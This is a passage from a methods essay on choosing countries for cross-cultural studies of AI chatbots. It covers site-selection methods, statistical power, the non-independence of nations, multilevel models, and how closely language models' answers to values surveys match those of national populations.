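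A most-different pair is useful for testing whether a psychological trait is universal, as Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine recommended in 2005. The researcher picks two populations that differ as much as possible in language, schooling, wealth and way of life. The more the populations differ, the more convincing it is to find the same result in both. If the results differ, the comparison doesn't show why.

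Their three-culture comparison helps with that by adding another population, so that the first and second differ mainly in one respect and the second and third mainly in another. For example, American and Indonesian students might have similar experience with chatbots but different family norms, while Indonesian students and Indonesian farm workers might share family norms but differ in experience. If both Indonesian groups follow the chatbot less than the Americans do, family norms are the better explanation. If only the farm workers differ from the other two groups, experience is the better explanation. The third population doesn't have to come from a third country, which makes the comparison cheaper. Real groups never match this neatly, however. Farm workers, for example, also differ from students in age and schooling.

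### Weighting by population or users

A company that cares more about how its chatbot affects the average user than about why countries differ should sample or weight countries in proportion to their users. A public health body might weight by population instead, which would put more than a third of the sample in India and China. India would need several sites, because its regions differ so much.

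An average can hide a serious problem in a country with few users. If the chatbot leads an extra 1% of users to make a decision they regret in a country with 90% of the users, and an extra 20% in a country with the other 10%, the weighted average is 2.9%, which describes neither country. Weighting by current users also favours places where people already have money, good internet connections and a language that the model handles well. A company about to expand into Nigeria should weight by the users it expects to have.

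### Starting from the suspected cause

Researchers need some idea of why a finding might vary between places before they choose where to test it. Many Labs 2 took a study from the United States and Hong Kong, about what people associate with living in the north or south of a city, and repeated it in many other countries, although there is no reason to expect the rich to live in the same part of every city. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* points out that a sound theory may predict different results in different places, so researchers can confirm the theory without reproducing the original pattern. To test whether the association depends on where the rich live, they should choose some cities with a rich north and others with a rich south, which individualism scores would not help them identify.

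The same reasoning applies to AI. If a model's safeguards fail more often in Hausa than in English, a likely cause is the shortage of Hausa text in its training data, so the next languages tested should vary in how much training text they have. If its legal advice is wrong abroad, the countries tested should have different legal systems. A cultural dimension is a good basis for choosing countries only if it could plausibly cause the difference. Individualism might matter when a chatbot advises a daughter to defy her parents, but each country's survey answers about obeying parents would measure the suspected cause more directly.

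In *A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability*, Deffner, Rohrer and McElreath (2022) argue that researchers need to know which inferences their data allow, as well as having large and diverse datasets. Their framework starts with a causal model of how the data came about, then uses simple graphical rules to work out how to analyse the data and how far the results generalise.

For the daughter and the chatbot, a researcher might draw these arrows, each pointing from a cause to its effect:

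- family norms → following the advice
- wealth → family norms
- wealth → schooling → following the advice
- language → quality of the chatbot's reply → following the advice

The individualism score is a rough national summary of family norms, not one of the causes in this diagram, and it rises with wealth. A researcher who picks one high-scoring and one low-scoring country therefore also varies wealth, schooling and probably language. The effects of family norms are then *confounded* with those of the other causes, meaning the data can't separate them.

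In the invented example below, only schooling affects the share of women who follow the advice, and each extra year lowers it by two percentage points.

| Country | Individualism score | Average schooling | Women who follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 13 years | 40% |
| B | Low | 8 years | 50% |
| C | Low | 13 years | 40% |

Comparing only A and B would suggest that low individualism makes women ten points more likely to follow the chatbot. Adding C shows that this is wrong, because C also has a low individualism score but its women respond exactly as women in A do. Adding a fourth country with a low score and little schooling, like B, would have led to the same mistake.

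Researchers who can't add Country C could compare women in A and B who have the same schooling, provided that both samples contain enough of them. This adjustment is wrong if family norms also determine how long daughters stay at school, because holding schooling constant then removes part of the norms' effect. Researchers can't tell from the table whether norms affect schooling or schooling affects norms, so they have to argue for one direction from other evidence.

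Language is especially hard to separate from culture in AI studies, because a chatbot may give worse or different advice in Indonesian. Researchers can write a single reply and have translators produce matching versions. They can also test Indonesians in English, but those who speak it well tend to be wealthier and better educated than other Indonesians. *Methods in causal inference part 3* classes inappropriately narrowing the population a study describes in this way as a source of bias in its own right. Tests of measurement invariance can't correct this bias, because they examine only the answers of people who took part.

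### Formal site selection

Statisticians and economists have turned the choice of places into a calculation. They developed their methods mainly for schools and districts, which they call sites, but a site can also be a country. Tipton's method has five steps:

1. Define the population to which the result should apply, and list every site in it.
2. Collect data on the traits that might change the effect, for all of those sites.
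3. Use cluster analysis to sort the sites into groups, called strata, whose members are alike on those traits.
4. Give each stratum its share of the sample. In Tipton's 2020 slides for the World Bank, a stratum with 20% of the population gets 20% of the sample.
5. Rank the sites in each stratum by how close they are to its average. Recruit from the top of the list, moving down when a site refuses.

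Tipton applied this method in retrospect to a trial of SimCalc, a mathematics programme, in 73 Texas schools. She used 26 traits to sort the state's 1,713 eligible schools into nine strata. The trial included no schools from one stratum, mostly small rural schools with many struggling pupils. Tipton calls such a gap a *coverage error*. Reweighting the results can't fix it, because the sample has no similar schools to weight more heavily. An AI study that tests only rich countries has the same defect if the model will also be sold in poor ones. The method suits studies with 20 or more sites, since a team that can test only four countries can't cover nine strata.

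Two other methods work with smaller numbers. *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues, 2024) describes *synthetic purposive sampling*, which Egami and Lee devised. The researcher looks for a set of sites whose traits can be combined to resemble those of each untested site. For example, if an untested country's traits were close to a mixture of three-quarters Netherlands and one-quarter Germany, the researcher would predict its result by weighting the Dutch and German results in the same proportions. This makes sense if effects combine in the same way as traits do.

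Montiel Olea and colleagues instead propose the *k-median* method, which uses only the nearest tested site to draw conclusions about each untested place. The researcher decides how many sites to test, k, then picks the k sites that minimise the total distance from every place to its nearest tested site.

The table illustrates the calculation with the cultural distance (CFst) between four countries, and gives the total for each country if it were the only one tested.

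| Country tested | To United States | To Sweden | To Colombia | To China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.150 | 0.367 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0 | 0.261 | 0.186 | 0.562 |
| Colombia | 0.102 | 0.261 | 0 | 0.182 | 0.545 |
| China | 0.150 | 0.186 | 0.182 | 0 | 0.518 |

The best single choice is the United States, which lies between the others. The best pair is the United States and China, because the United States can then represent both Sweden and Colombia, for a total of 0.115 + 0.102 = 0.217. Montiel Olea and colleagues also allow countries to be weighted, and weighting by population makes China the best single choice. The answer therefore depends on the researcher's non-statistical choices about which countries to list and whom to serve.

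The chosen set is guaranteed to minimise the worst-case loss from wrong decisions about where to adopt a policy only if certain conditions hold. One condition is that the direct distance between two places can't exceed the distance by way of a third. CFst breaks this condition, since Sweden and Colombia are 0.261 apart directly but only 0.217 apart by way of the United States. Taking the square root of every distance fixes the problem for these four countries and leads to the same choices. Another condition is that effects can differ a lot between places. If they hardly differ, using only the nearest site wastes data, and the researcher should pool the results.

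Formal methods can also select different countries. Montiel Olea and colleagues supposed that a researcher could study only six of the 15 European countries where an earlier team had asked people about high-skilled and low-skilled immigrants. Using traits such as national income, unemployment and existing support for immigration, the k-median method selected Denmark, France, Ireland, Slovenia, Sweden and Switzerland. Only Denmark and Switzerland were also selected by synthetic purposive sampling. The k-median method predicted the British result from France alone, while synthetic purposive sampling relied mostly on the Netherlands. Montiel Olea and colleagues acknowledge that the selection is sensitive to how the traits are weighted, and that there is no obvious best way to weight them.

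The evidence is mixed on whether such calculations beat a random draw. In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024) used South Asian data to compare policies based on experiments in different places. Policies based on randomly selected sites, or on the sites with the largest expected effects, were much worse than policies based on sites chosen by their own method. But *AExGym* (2024), a collection of tests for experimental designs, includes a task of predicting whether a treatment helps or harms at unmeasured sites, and random selection did better there than a standard optimal-design method. These results don't contradict each other, because they come from different methods and tasks, but they show that a formal method doesn't always beat random selection.

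A random draw of only a few countries can miss a whole region. If two of the ten countries on a list are in Africa, a random draw of four has a one-in-three chance of including neither. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a more targeted safeguard. The researcher names one specific threat in advance, such as the chatbot's future users being poorer than the people in the study, and chooses sites to protect against the worst shift in that direction. This seems well suited to AI because companies often know roughly how their next users will differ from their current ones.

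### Choosing four countries from ten

Suppose a team can afford to test four of the following ten countries. The individualism scores are Hofstede's originals. His list has no separate scores for Egypt and Nigeria, so the table uses his scores for the Arab countries and West Africa. The quadrants are approximate.

| Country | Individualism | Map quadrant |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | Traditional, self-expression |
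| Germany | 67 | Secular, self-expression |
| India | 48 | Traditional, survival |
| Japan | 46 | Secular, self-expression |
| Brazil | 38 | Traditional, self-expression |
| Egypt | 38 | Traditional, survival |
| Mexico | 30 | Traditional, self-expression |
| Nigeria | 20 | Traditional, survival |
| South Korea | 18 | Secular, survival |
| Indonesia | 14 | Traditional, survival |

Four evenly spaced individualism scores from 14 to 91 would be 14, 40, 65 and 91. The countries nearest to these scores are, respectively, Indonesia, Brazil or Egypt, Germany, and the United States. Brazil is a better choice than Egypt because it has its own score.

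The quadrants alone don't determine which countries to test, because one of them contains four of the ten. If the team takes the most populous country in each quadrant, it gets the United States, Japan, South Korea and India. This selection depends on counting the United States as traditional, as Inglehart and Welzel's 2005 map does. If a newer map put the United States just on the secular-rational side, it would replace Japan, and Brazil would take the place the United States had held.

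To compare cultural distance from the United States, the team could start with the CFst figures for Brazil (0.072), Japan (0.115), Indonesia (0.178) and Egypt (0.234). The most evenly spaced set from the United States to Egypt includes Brazil and Indonesia. Calculating the distances for the remaining five countries might change this set.

| Basis | Countries chosen |
|---|---|
| Individualism, evenly spread | United States, Germany, Brazil, Indonesia |
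| Quadrant, most populous country in each | United States, Japan, South Korea, India |
| CFst from the United States, evenly spread | United States, Brazil, Indonesia, Egypt |

Only the United States is in all three sets, and Nigeria and Mexico are in none. The quadrant set has no country from Africa or Latin America, and half of it is the East Asian contrast that Krys and colleagues found so common. But it partly separates wealth from traditional values, since the United States and India are both traditional but are the richest and poorest of the four.

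The countries in the individualism set are in the same order by average income as by individualism, so any steady trend across them could be due to either. This is a serious flaw in the set that looks the most systematic. The CFst set has nearly the same problem, because average income at market exchange rates falls with each step in cultural distance from the United States.

A team that suspects individualism explains differences in its results could choose the United States, South Korea, India and Indonesia. The two rich countries have very different individualism scores (91 for the United States and 18 for South Korea), and the two poorer ones also differ (48 for India and 14 for Indonesia). If individualism matters, results should differ between the United States and South Korea, and between India and Indonesia, in the same direction. If only wealth matters, the two rich countries should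 have similar results, and so should the two poorer ones.

Even this design depends on the old scores, which may overstate individualism in India and understate it in South Korea. If South Korea isn't clearly collectivist, the contrast between the two rich countries largely disappears. The team would then do better to look for the contrast within countries, by recruiting richer and poorer families with strict and relaxed views on obedience in both Seoul and Jakarta.

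## How many countries a test needs and how different they must be

A team that tests a chatbot in the United States, South Korea, India and Indonesia can learn whether its finding holds in those four countries, but much less about why the results differ or about the rest of the world, even with 10,000 participants in each. Learning about either depends mainly on how many countries the team tests and how much they differ. Many Labs 2 repeated 28 psychological studies with 15,305 people in 36 countries, but had too little cultural variety to settle whether culture matters.

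### What Many Labs 2 tested

*Many labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) split 28 studies into sets of 13 and 15 and ran each set in about half of its 125 samples. Fifteen of the 28 original findings replicated at the usual 5% significance threshold. Most effects were smaller than in the original studies, and the median standardised difference fell from 0.60 to 0.15.

The project was designed mainly to test whether effects vary with the sample and setting. Researchers measure this variation with *tau*, the standard deviation of the true effects across samples after allowing for chance. Tau exceeded 0.20 for only one of the 28 effects. In *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory*, Will Gervais (2021) thinks this weakens a common excuse for failed replications, which is that a study worked in one place and not another because of some unnoticed difference between, say, Toledo,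 Ohio, and Topeka, Kansas.

Klein and colleagues also compared cultures in an exploratory analysis. They gave each country a "WEIRDness" score by averaging five measures, one for each word in the acronym, and compared countries above and below the mean score of 0.7. The three effects that differed significantly concerned what people associate with the north and south of a city, formal and intuitive reasoning, and whether people see side effects as intentional. The original researchers had already reported cultural differences in the first two.

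Splitting the score into two categories loses information. The split grouped South Africa with China and India rather than with Australia and New Zealand. If a score follows a bell curve, splitting it at the mean lowers its correlation with any other variable by about a fifth.

Other researchers have nevertheless treated the result as evidence about culture. For their 2024 paper, *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, Robin Schimmelpfennig and colleagues checked 403 articles that cited Many Labs 2. Fifty cited it in connection with culture or WEIRD samples, and at least two other papers adopted the WEIRDness score.

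### How similar the samples were

Many Labs 2 covered a narrow range of cultures, with 39% of its participants in the United States. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that 91% of its samples came from countries with a cultural distance (CFst) of less than 0.15 from the United States, although distances worldwide reach about 0.3. This problem is called *range restriction*. If researchers test only countries that differ little on a trait, they may miss that trait's effect.

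An earlier draft by Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, *A Problem in Theory and More*, puts the average cultural distance from the United States at 0.062 per participant and 0.055 per site, both below Germany's 0.069. The comparison is slightly unfair because the averages include the Americans, whose distance is zero. Without them, the average participant's country was roughly 0.1 from the United States, about as far as Colombia. The project did include some cultural variety, but a large American group and many fairly similar countries outweighed it.

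Even these distances probably overstate how much the participants differed, because they are measured between national populations, whereas Many Labs 2 recruited at universities and online. A student in Delhi may have more in common with a student in Boston than the two countries' averages suggest. This kind of recruitment would also reach almost none of the more than 700 million adults who have never been to school.

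Klein and colleagues also assigned all participants to the country where they took part. Almost 16% had been born elsewhere, and the share reached 61% at some sites in the United Arab Emirates and 45% in Canada. Some people the project counted as Canadian may therefore have grown up in a country it classed as less WEIRD.

### Whether the project could have detected cultural differences

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used simulations to estimate the project's *power*, the chance that a test detects an effect that really exists. They invented effects that weaken with cultural distance from the United States, according to this equation:

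effect in a country = American effect × (1 − influence × country's distance / greatest distance)

"Influence" is 0 if culture makes no difference, 0.5 (moderate) if the effect is half as large in the most distant countries, and 1 (strong) if it disappears there. The table applies the equation to an effect of 0.5 in the United States and uses China's distance as the maximum.

| Country | Distance from the United States | No influence | Moderate influence | Strong influence |
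|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Germany | 0.069 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| China | 0.150 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

For each level of influence, they simulated 1,000 studies, each with 60 samples from countries in the same proportions as in Many Labs 2. They set the American effect at 0.35, a typical size in social psychology, and applied Many Labs 2's tests. Three of these tests (Q, tau and I²) check for any variation between samples, and the fourth compares countries on either side of the WEIRDness split.

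| Level of cultural influence | Q | Tau | I² | WEIRDness comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Moderate | 1% | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Strong | 6% | 44% | 32% | 28% |
| Share of real studies with a positive result | 39% | 32% | 46% | 11% |

Even if an effect disappeared in the most distant countries, the WEIRDness comparison would have missed the difference 72% of the time. With moderate influence, the tests had about as much power as a two-group experiment with six people per group. Power was probably even lower for most of the real effects, because the median effect in Many Labs 2 was less than half the 0.35 used in the simulation.

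The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that the real studies varied between samples more often than the simulated ones did, and take this as a sign of strong variation that the tests measured badly. But in the simulation only culture made effects vary. Real samples also differ in translation, recruitment and how carefully people answer, all of which affect Q, tau and I². The WEIRDness comparison is more relevant. It found three differences, when it should have found about one if culture had a moderate influence on all 28 effects and about eight if the influence was strong. Culture might have a fairly moderate influence on most of the effects, or a strong influence on a few and none on the rest.

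The equation also covers only effects that shrink with distance from the United States. An effect that was strongest in India, or that depended on something unrelated to CFst, would need a different simulation.

### What the re-analysis found

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also re-analysed the real data. They replaced the two-way split with each country's CFst from the United States, and in some analyses used participants' countries of birth instead of the countries where they took part. Before looking at the results, they picked four studies for which both theory and earlier evidence predicted cultural differences. Using CFst, they found significant differences in two of those four and in two other studies. When they classified people by birth country, they found no significant differences in any study, partly because they had to exclude 1,735 people from countries with too few participants.

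A further analysis compared migrants with other participants in the United States and found that the two groups behaved differently in 12 of 23 studies. This supports recording where people were born, but it is weak evidence about whether culture affects the findings, because the researchers added migration status as a control variable. That tests whether migrants answered differently overall, not whether the experiment affected them differently.

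The new measures did not substantially change the original conclusion. This largely negative result is credible because Schimmelpfennig's team, which included the three researchers who coined "WEIRD" and the lead developer of CFst, had reasons to hope for a different one. Because of its low power, Many Labs 2 is not good evidence that culture hardly matters or that it matters a lot.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the project could have had more statistical power, even with fewer participants in total, if it had recruited far fewer Americans and spread its other sites more evenly. They also recommend giving each person fewer studies, because people may stop paying attention during a long series. Their simulation code is public, so a team planning an AI study can enter its own list of countries and check the power before recruiting.

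### Why more people can't replace more countries

Recruiting more people makes each country's average more precise, but it doesn't show how much countries differ from one another. Suppose a team wants to estimate the average effect of a chatbot's advice across all countries. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in its estimate, is:

√(B²/k + W²/(k × n))

Here k is the number of countries, n is the number of people in each, B is the standard deviation between countries and W is the standard deviation within them. The table uses B = 0.5 and W = 1, so 20% of the variance is between countries, and it assumes the countries were chosen at random.

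| Countries | People in each | Total people | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 0.255 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0.250 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 0.094 |

Spreading the original 400 people over 40 countries instead of four reduces the error by almost two-thirds, while recruiting a hundred times as many people in the same four countries barely reduces it. Tests of models without human participants have the same limit. A researcher can run a prompt 100,000 times in each of four languages at little cost, but this doesn't increase the number of languages tested.

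This limit doesn't apply to every question. Four large samples are enough to establish that an effect exists in each of four countries. They are also enough to test whether deferential people follow the chatbot more often than less deferential people in the same country, because that comparison is between individuals.

#### Intervals for two real correlations

Researchers often correlate their results with a country score. An experiment with AI users in ten countries produced a correlation of 0.52, and Fukui's correlation between power distance and the behaviour of AI agents in 16 languages was 0.474. Both correlations are very uncertain, despite their apparent size, because they are based on so few countries or languages.

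The usual way to calculate a 95% confidence interval has three steps:

1. Convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a more regular chance error than r.
2. Add and subtract 1.96/√(k − 3), where k is the number of countries.
3. Convert both ends back to correlations.

Using Fisher's z-transformation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.52 across ten countries runs from about −0.16 to 0.87. For a correlation of 0.474 across 16 languages, it runs from about −0.03 to 0.79. Either result could come from a very strong relationship or from none.

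The same formula can be used to work out how many countries a study needs. For 80% power at the 5% threshold, the number is about (2.80/z)² + 3, where z is now calculated from the true correlation.

| True correlation | Countries needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.4 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 14 |

If the true correlation is 0.5, a study with ten countries has about a 31% chance of detecting it, and one with 16 has about a 51% chance. Any significant result from the ten-country study will also exaggerate the relationship, because only correlations above about 0.63 reach significance in a sample that small. A researcher who tries all six of Hofstede's dimensions and reports the best one makes a false positive more likely.

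#### How range restriction raises the number

These figures assume that the countries cover the full range of the score. If they cover less of it, the correlation shrinks, because the trait varies less while everything else that affects the results varies as much as before. When the standard deviation of the score among the tested countries is a fraction u of its full value, a correlation R becomes:

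R × u / √(1 − R² + R² × u²)

Suppose the correlation R is 0.5 and the tested countries have half the usual spread, so u is 0.5. The expected correlation falls to 0.25/√0.8125, or about 0.28, and the number of countries needed for 80% power rises from 29 to about 100. Splitting the score at its mean reduces the correlation less, from 0.5 to about 0.4, which raises the number needed to 47.

A team that can't test in 29 countries can therefore gain a lot by choosing countries that differ widely on the suspected cause. It should measure that difference among the people it recruits, since students from very different countries may have similar views. It should also avoid a set of countries in which wealth or language varies with the suspected cause.

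### Countries that share a history

All of these calculations treat each country as a separate piece of evidence. But neighbouring countries exchange people and ideas, and countries whose people share ancestors may inherit the same customs. Tonga and Tuvalu are more than 1,500 kilometres apart but have similar languages and customs because their people descend from the same Polynesian population. Statisticians call this *non-independence*. If a sample of ten countries were five pairs of exact duplicates, a correlation of 0.52 would be based on only five cases, and its 95% interval would run from about −0.67 to 0.96.

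No two countries are exact duplicates, but those that are close together or have related languages tend to score alike on the culture measures researchers use most. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, estimated that geographic closeness and related languages together often explained more than half of the variation in the national measures they examined. Related languages alone accounted for about 50% of the variation on the traditional–secular axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map and about 80% on the survival–self-expression axis. Countries with related languages also tended to have similar levels of individualism and cultural tightness.

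Most studies don't control for this. Claessens and colleagues reviewed 100 highly cited articles, 50 on economic development and 50 on cultural values. Only 42% of the development articles and 8% of the values articles included at least one analysis that tried to control for it. Articles in more prestigious journals were, if anything, less likely to do so.

To measure this harm, Claessens and colleagues simulated two causally unrelated traits across 236 nations. A sound test should find a significant relationship about 5% of the time. The table gives the rates when both traits clustered strongly, either among neighbours or among countries with related languages.

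| Method | False positives when neighbours are alike | False positives when countries with related languages are alike |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 77% | 36% |
| Separate baseline for each continent | 35% | Little improvement |
| Separate baseline for each language family | Above 50% | 32% |
| Average of the first trait within 2,000 km | 6% | Little improvement |
| Model of geographic closeness | 23% | Still too many |
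| Model of language ancestry | Still too many | Eliminated |

Most of the common remedies failed. Controlling for the average within 2,000 kilometres dealt with similarity between neighbouring countries, but it left too little power to reliably detect a true correlation of 0.3. Of the two models in the last rows, one assumes that countries are more alike the closer they are on a map, and the other that they are more alike the more closely related their languages are. Both kept more power, but each worked well only against the kind of clustering it assumes.

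Claessens and colleagues then re-analysed 12 published correlations. After they controlled for geography, language ancestry or both, six had 95% intervals that included zero, four of them about economic development and two about values. This doesn't mean that half of all such findings are false, because there were only 12 cases and the re-analysis mostly tested the first simple correlation in each paper, without the controls that its authors added later. An interval that includes zero is also compatible with a real relationship. But the result is a good reason to distrust a correlation across countries when researchers haven't considered shared history.

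#### Whether to control for it by default

Plamen Akaliyski, who also worked on the revised individualism scores, objected that these controls shouldn't be the default, because they can introduce bias as well as remove it. Claessens and colleagues replied that he had misread parts of their argument and overstated the dangers. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) develops the objection with simulations in which controlling by default can remove bias, improve precision, have no effect, reduce precision or create bias. It recommends starting from a causal model of the particular question.

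Whether a study should control for geography depends on its causal model. Suppose neighbouring countries have similar family norms and speak languages that a chatbot handles equally badly. Controlling for geography is useful here, because the effect of poor replies may otherwise look like an effect of family norms. But if everyone gets replies of equal quality, and geography affects people's decisions only through family norms, the control removes much of the variation in norms that the study needs and makes its estimate less precise.

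The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, another reply from Claessens's team, stresses that a control works best when it matches the way the similarities arose. Neither side defends ignoring non-independence, which most researchers still do. A sensible approach is to draw the causal model first, then report the result with and without the control it implies.

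Claessens has a tutorial on fitting these models in R, and the geographic version needs only each country's latitude and longitude. Ten countries, though, give too few pairs to estimate how quickly similarity fades with distance, so researchers running small studies should deal with the problem when they choose countries. Five Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America add less independent evidence than five countries from different regions and language families. Alternatively, a team can choose two related countries in each of several regions, one high and one low on the suspected cause, and check whether the difference goes in the same direction in each pair.

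### Multilevel models with few countries

Researchers with data on individuals in several countries often use a *multilevel model*, a regression that separates variation between individuals from variation between countries. In its simplest form:

outcome = effects of the person's traits + effects of the country's traits + country's deviation + person's deviation

In the chatbot study, the outcome might be how willing a woman is to follow the advice. Her schooling is a personal trait, and her country's individualism score is a country trait. The two deviations capture what the measured traits don't explain.

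An ordinary regression on 4,000 people in four countries would treat the individualism score as if it had 4,000 independent values, when it has only four. A multilevel model prevents this serious mistake, but the score still has only four values. Bryan and Jenkins's *Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects* describes the analysis in two steps. A researcher first estimates each country's level of the outcome after adjusting for its people's traits, then regresses those levels on the country scores. The sample size in the second step is the number of countries.

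According to Bryan and Jenkins, large national samples give reliable estimates of individual effects, but with few countries a multilevel model tends to underestimate how much countries vary. Its standard errors are then too small, so researchers find effects of country traits that aren't there. Bryan and Jenkins cite Maas and Hox's rule that, for ordinary outcomes, ten groups are enough for unbiased estimates of effects, 30 for good estimates of variation between groups, and 50 for accurate standard errors. *Estimation of country-level effects in cross-national survey research using multilevel modelling* (Damian, Meuleman and van Oorschot, 2022) reports recommendations ranging from 15 to 50 countries, depending on how complex the model is.

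Two corrections make smaller studies more trustworthy. Fitting the model by *restricted maximum likelihood*, an option in most statistical software, reduces the underestimate of variation between countries. The second correction is to test the effect of a country trait against a t-distribution, which allows for small samples, instead of the normal curve that many programs use by default. The t-distribution's degrees of freedom, which determine how strict the test is, are roughly the number of countries minus the number of country traits minus one.

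A test with ten countries and one country trait has eight degrees of freedom, so an estimate has to be at least 2.31 times its standard error to be significant, compared with 1.96 under the normal curve. With four countries, it has to be at least 4.30 times. Small-sample corrections can make confidence intervals about right with as few as five countries if the data are well behaved, but those intervals will usually be too wide to be much use. Each added country trait uses another degree of freedom, so a study of ten countries shouldn't include individualism, income and internet access together.

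Yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a woman took the job, are harder to analyse. Bryan and Jenkins warn that standard errors in models of these outcomes are also too small and have no convenient correction. A researcher could instead ask how likely she is to take the job on a scale from 0 to 100, or use the two-step method and plot each country's percentage against its score. The plot also clearly shows when one country is responsible for the whole trend.

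Multilevel models also treat the countries' deviations as random draws from a common pool, which is doubtful when researchers chose the countries by convenience. With only four countries, it is usually better to estimate the effect separately in each and publish all four estimates with their intervals. The team can then test whether particular countries differ, for example whether the advice sways Indonesians more than Americans, without claiming that individualism is the reason.

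## Comparing models' survey answers with those of national populations

Researchers can have a language model answer a questionnaire thousands of times without recruiting participants. The WVS and Hofstede's website already provide answers or scores for dozens of countries, so researchers can ask a model the same questions and measure how far its answers are from each country's. This largely solves the shortage of countries described in the previous section. Researchers still have to choose which countries to include and how to measure distance, and either choice can change the result.

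In the invented example below, a model and the people of two countries answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Question | Model | Country A average | Country B average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is divorce justifiable? | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| How much do you trust the police? | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| How important is work? | 7 | 9 | 6 |

The model's answers differ from Country A's by an average of 2 points and from Country B's by about 1.7, so by this measure the model looks closer to B. But its answers have a correlation of 1 with A's and no correlation with B's. Researchers have used both measures, and others have compared rankings or the whole distribution of answers.

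### Where the correlation of −0.70 came from

The best-known early comparison dates from 2023. Atari, Xue and colleagues, in *Which Humans?*, compared OpenAI's GPT with 94,278 WVS respondents in 65 nations, in three steps:

1. They put each question to GPT 1,000 times, to get a sample about as large as a country's, and kept 262 variables.
2. For each nation, they correlated GPT's average answers with the nation's average answers across those variables. This gave each nation one similarity score.
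3. They correlated the similarity scores with cultural distance (CFst) from the United States, which was available for 49 of the nations.

The correlation was −0.70, with a 95% interval of about −0.82 to −0.52 by the method in the previous section. The further a nation was from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

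The two measures in this correlation are not fully independent, because CFst also comes from WVS answers. If GPT answers somewhat like Americans, it will almost inevitably resemble a nation less when that nation's answers differ more from Americans'. The correlation of −0.70 therefore mostly restates the finding that GPT resembles Americans, and doesn't explain it. Atari and colleagues found that GPT's resemblance to a nation correlated even more strongly with the United Nations' Human Development Index and with national income (0.85 for each), so wealth predicted the resemblance at least as well as culture did.

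A model can be closer to the United States than to any other country and still not be close to it. When Atari and colleagues reduced the survey answers to 20 underlying components, GPT was an outlier from every nation on two of them. They also gave GPT a test of thinking style, in which the respondent picks the two words that belong together from a set of three, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". Of 31 human populations, GPT was most like people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland, so its resemblance to Americans didn't carry over exactly to this task.

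### What newer models show

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that five GPT models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Later models still tend to resemble these countries, though not uniformly. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave Hofstede's 2013 questionnaire to six models and added up the gaps between each model's scores on six cultural dimensions and a country's published scores. With English prompts that named no country, GPT-5 was 76.75 points from the United States, or about 13 per dimension, and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 68.5 and 76.25 points away. Both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China even when prompted in Chinese to answer as Chinese people.

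The older GPT-4's survey answers were closer to China's (a distance of 127.75 points) than to those of the United States (191.75), although they were far from both. GPT-4.1's answers came within 89.25 points of China's when it was prompted in Chinese. A model's version can apparently matter more than the country where it was built.

With only two countries to compare, a model with no particular culture can also look American. On Hofstede's original scores, a respondent who scored 50 on all six dimensions would be 109 points from the United States in total and 159 from China. Luther and Brown would class that as a "soft" alignment with the United States, because the average gap per dimension is between 15 and 20 points. GPT-5 and the DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than that, so middling answers don't fully explain their results. The exact distances are hard to interpret because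 they depend on constants that Luther and Brown chose.

### How the choice of countries shaped the results

#### Three places that differ widely

In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, Masoud and colleagues chose the United States, China and the Arab countries because their published scores differ widely. They had three models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as a person from each place, then checked whether the models ranked the three correctly on each dimension, which avoids the problem of the constants. They scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse, and 0 on average for random guesses. GPT-4 averaged 0.11, GPT-3.5 −0.39 and Llama 2 −0.73.

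Three places are too few for this method. A random ordering would put each place in the wrong position two-thirds of the time. Averaged over the models, the error rates were 81% for the United States, 82% for the Arab countries and 67% for China, so the best result was no better than chance. GPT-4 placed China correctly on four of the six dimensions, which Masoud and colleagues took as a sign that it understood Chinese culture better. If the dimensions are independent, random ordering would do at least as well about 10% of the time. Masoud and colleagues also wondered whether the number of countries affects the results.

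#### Twenty countries with their own languages

In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested five American and five Chinese models on 20 countries. They looked for languages that have many native speakers and belong mainly to one country, then prompted each model in each of the 20 languages to answer as an average person from each country.

The models gave similar, middling answers whichever country they were supposed to represent. India therefore had the smallest gap between the models' scores and the published ones, simply because its published scores are close to the average of all 20 countries. To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues calculated a deviation ratio:

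deviation ratio = country's distance from the 20-country average / models' distance from the country

The ratio is a country's distance from the average divided by the models' error on its scores. A country 24 points from the average has a ratio of 2 if the models miss its scores by 12. The United States had the highest ratio at 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13. China's ratio was 0.87, and Bangladesh had the lowest at 0.59.

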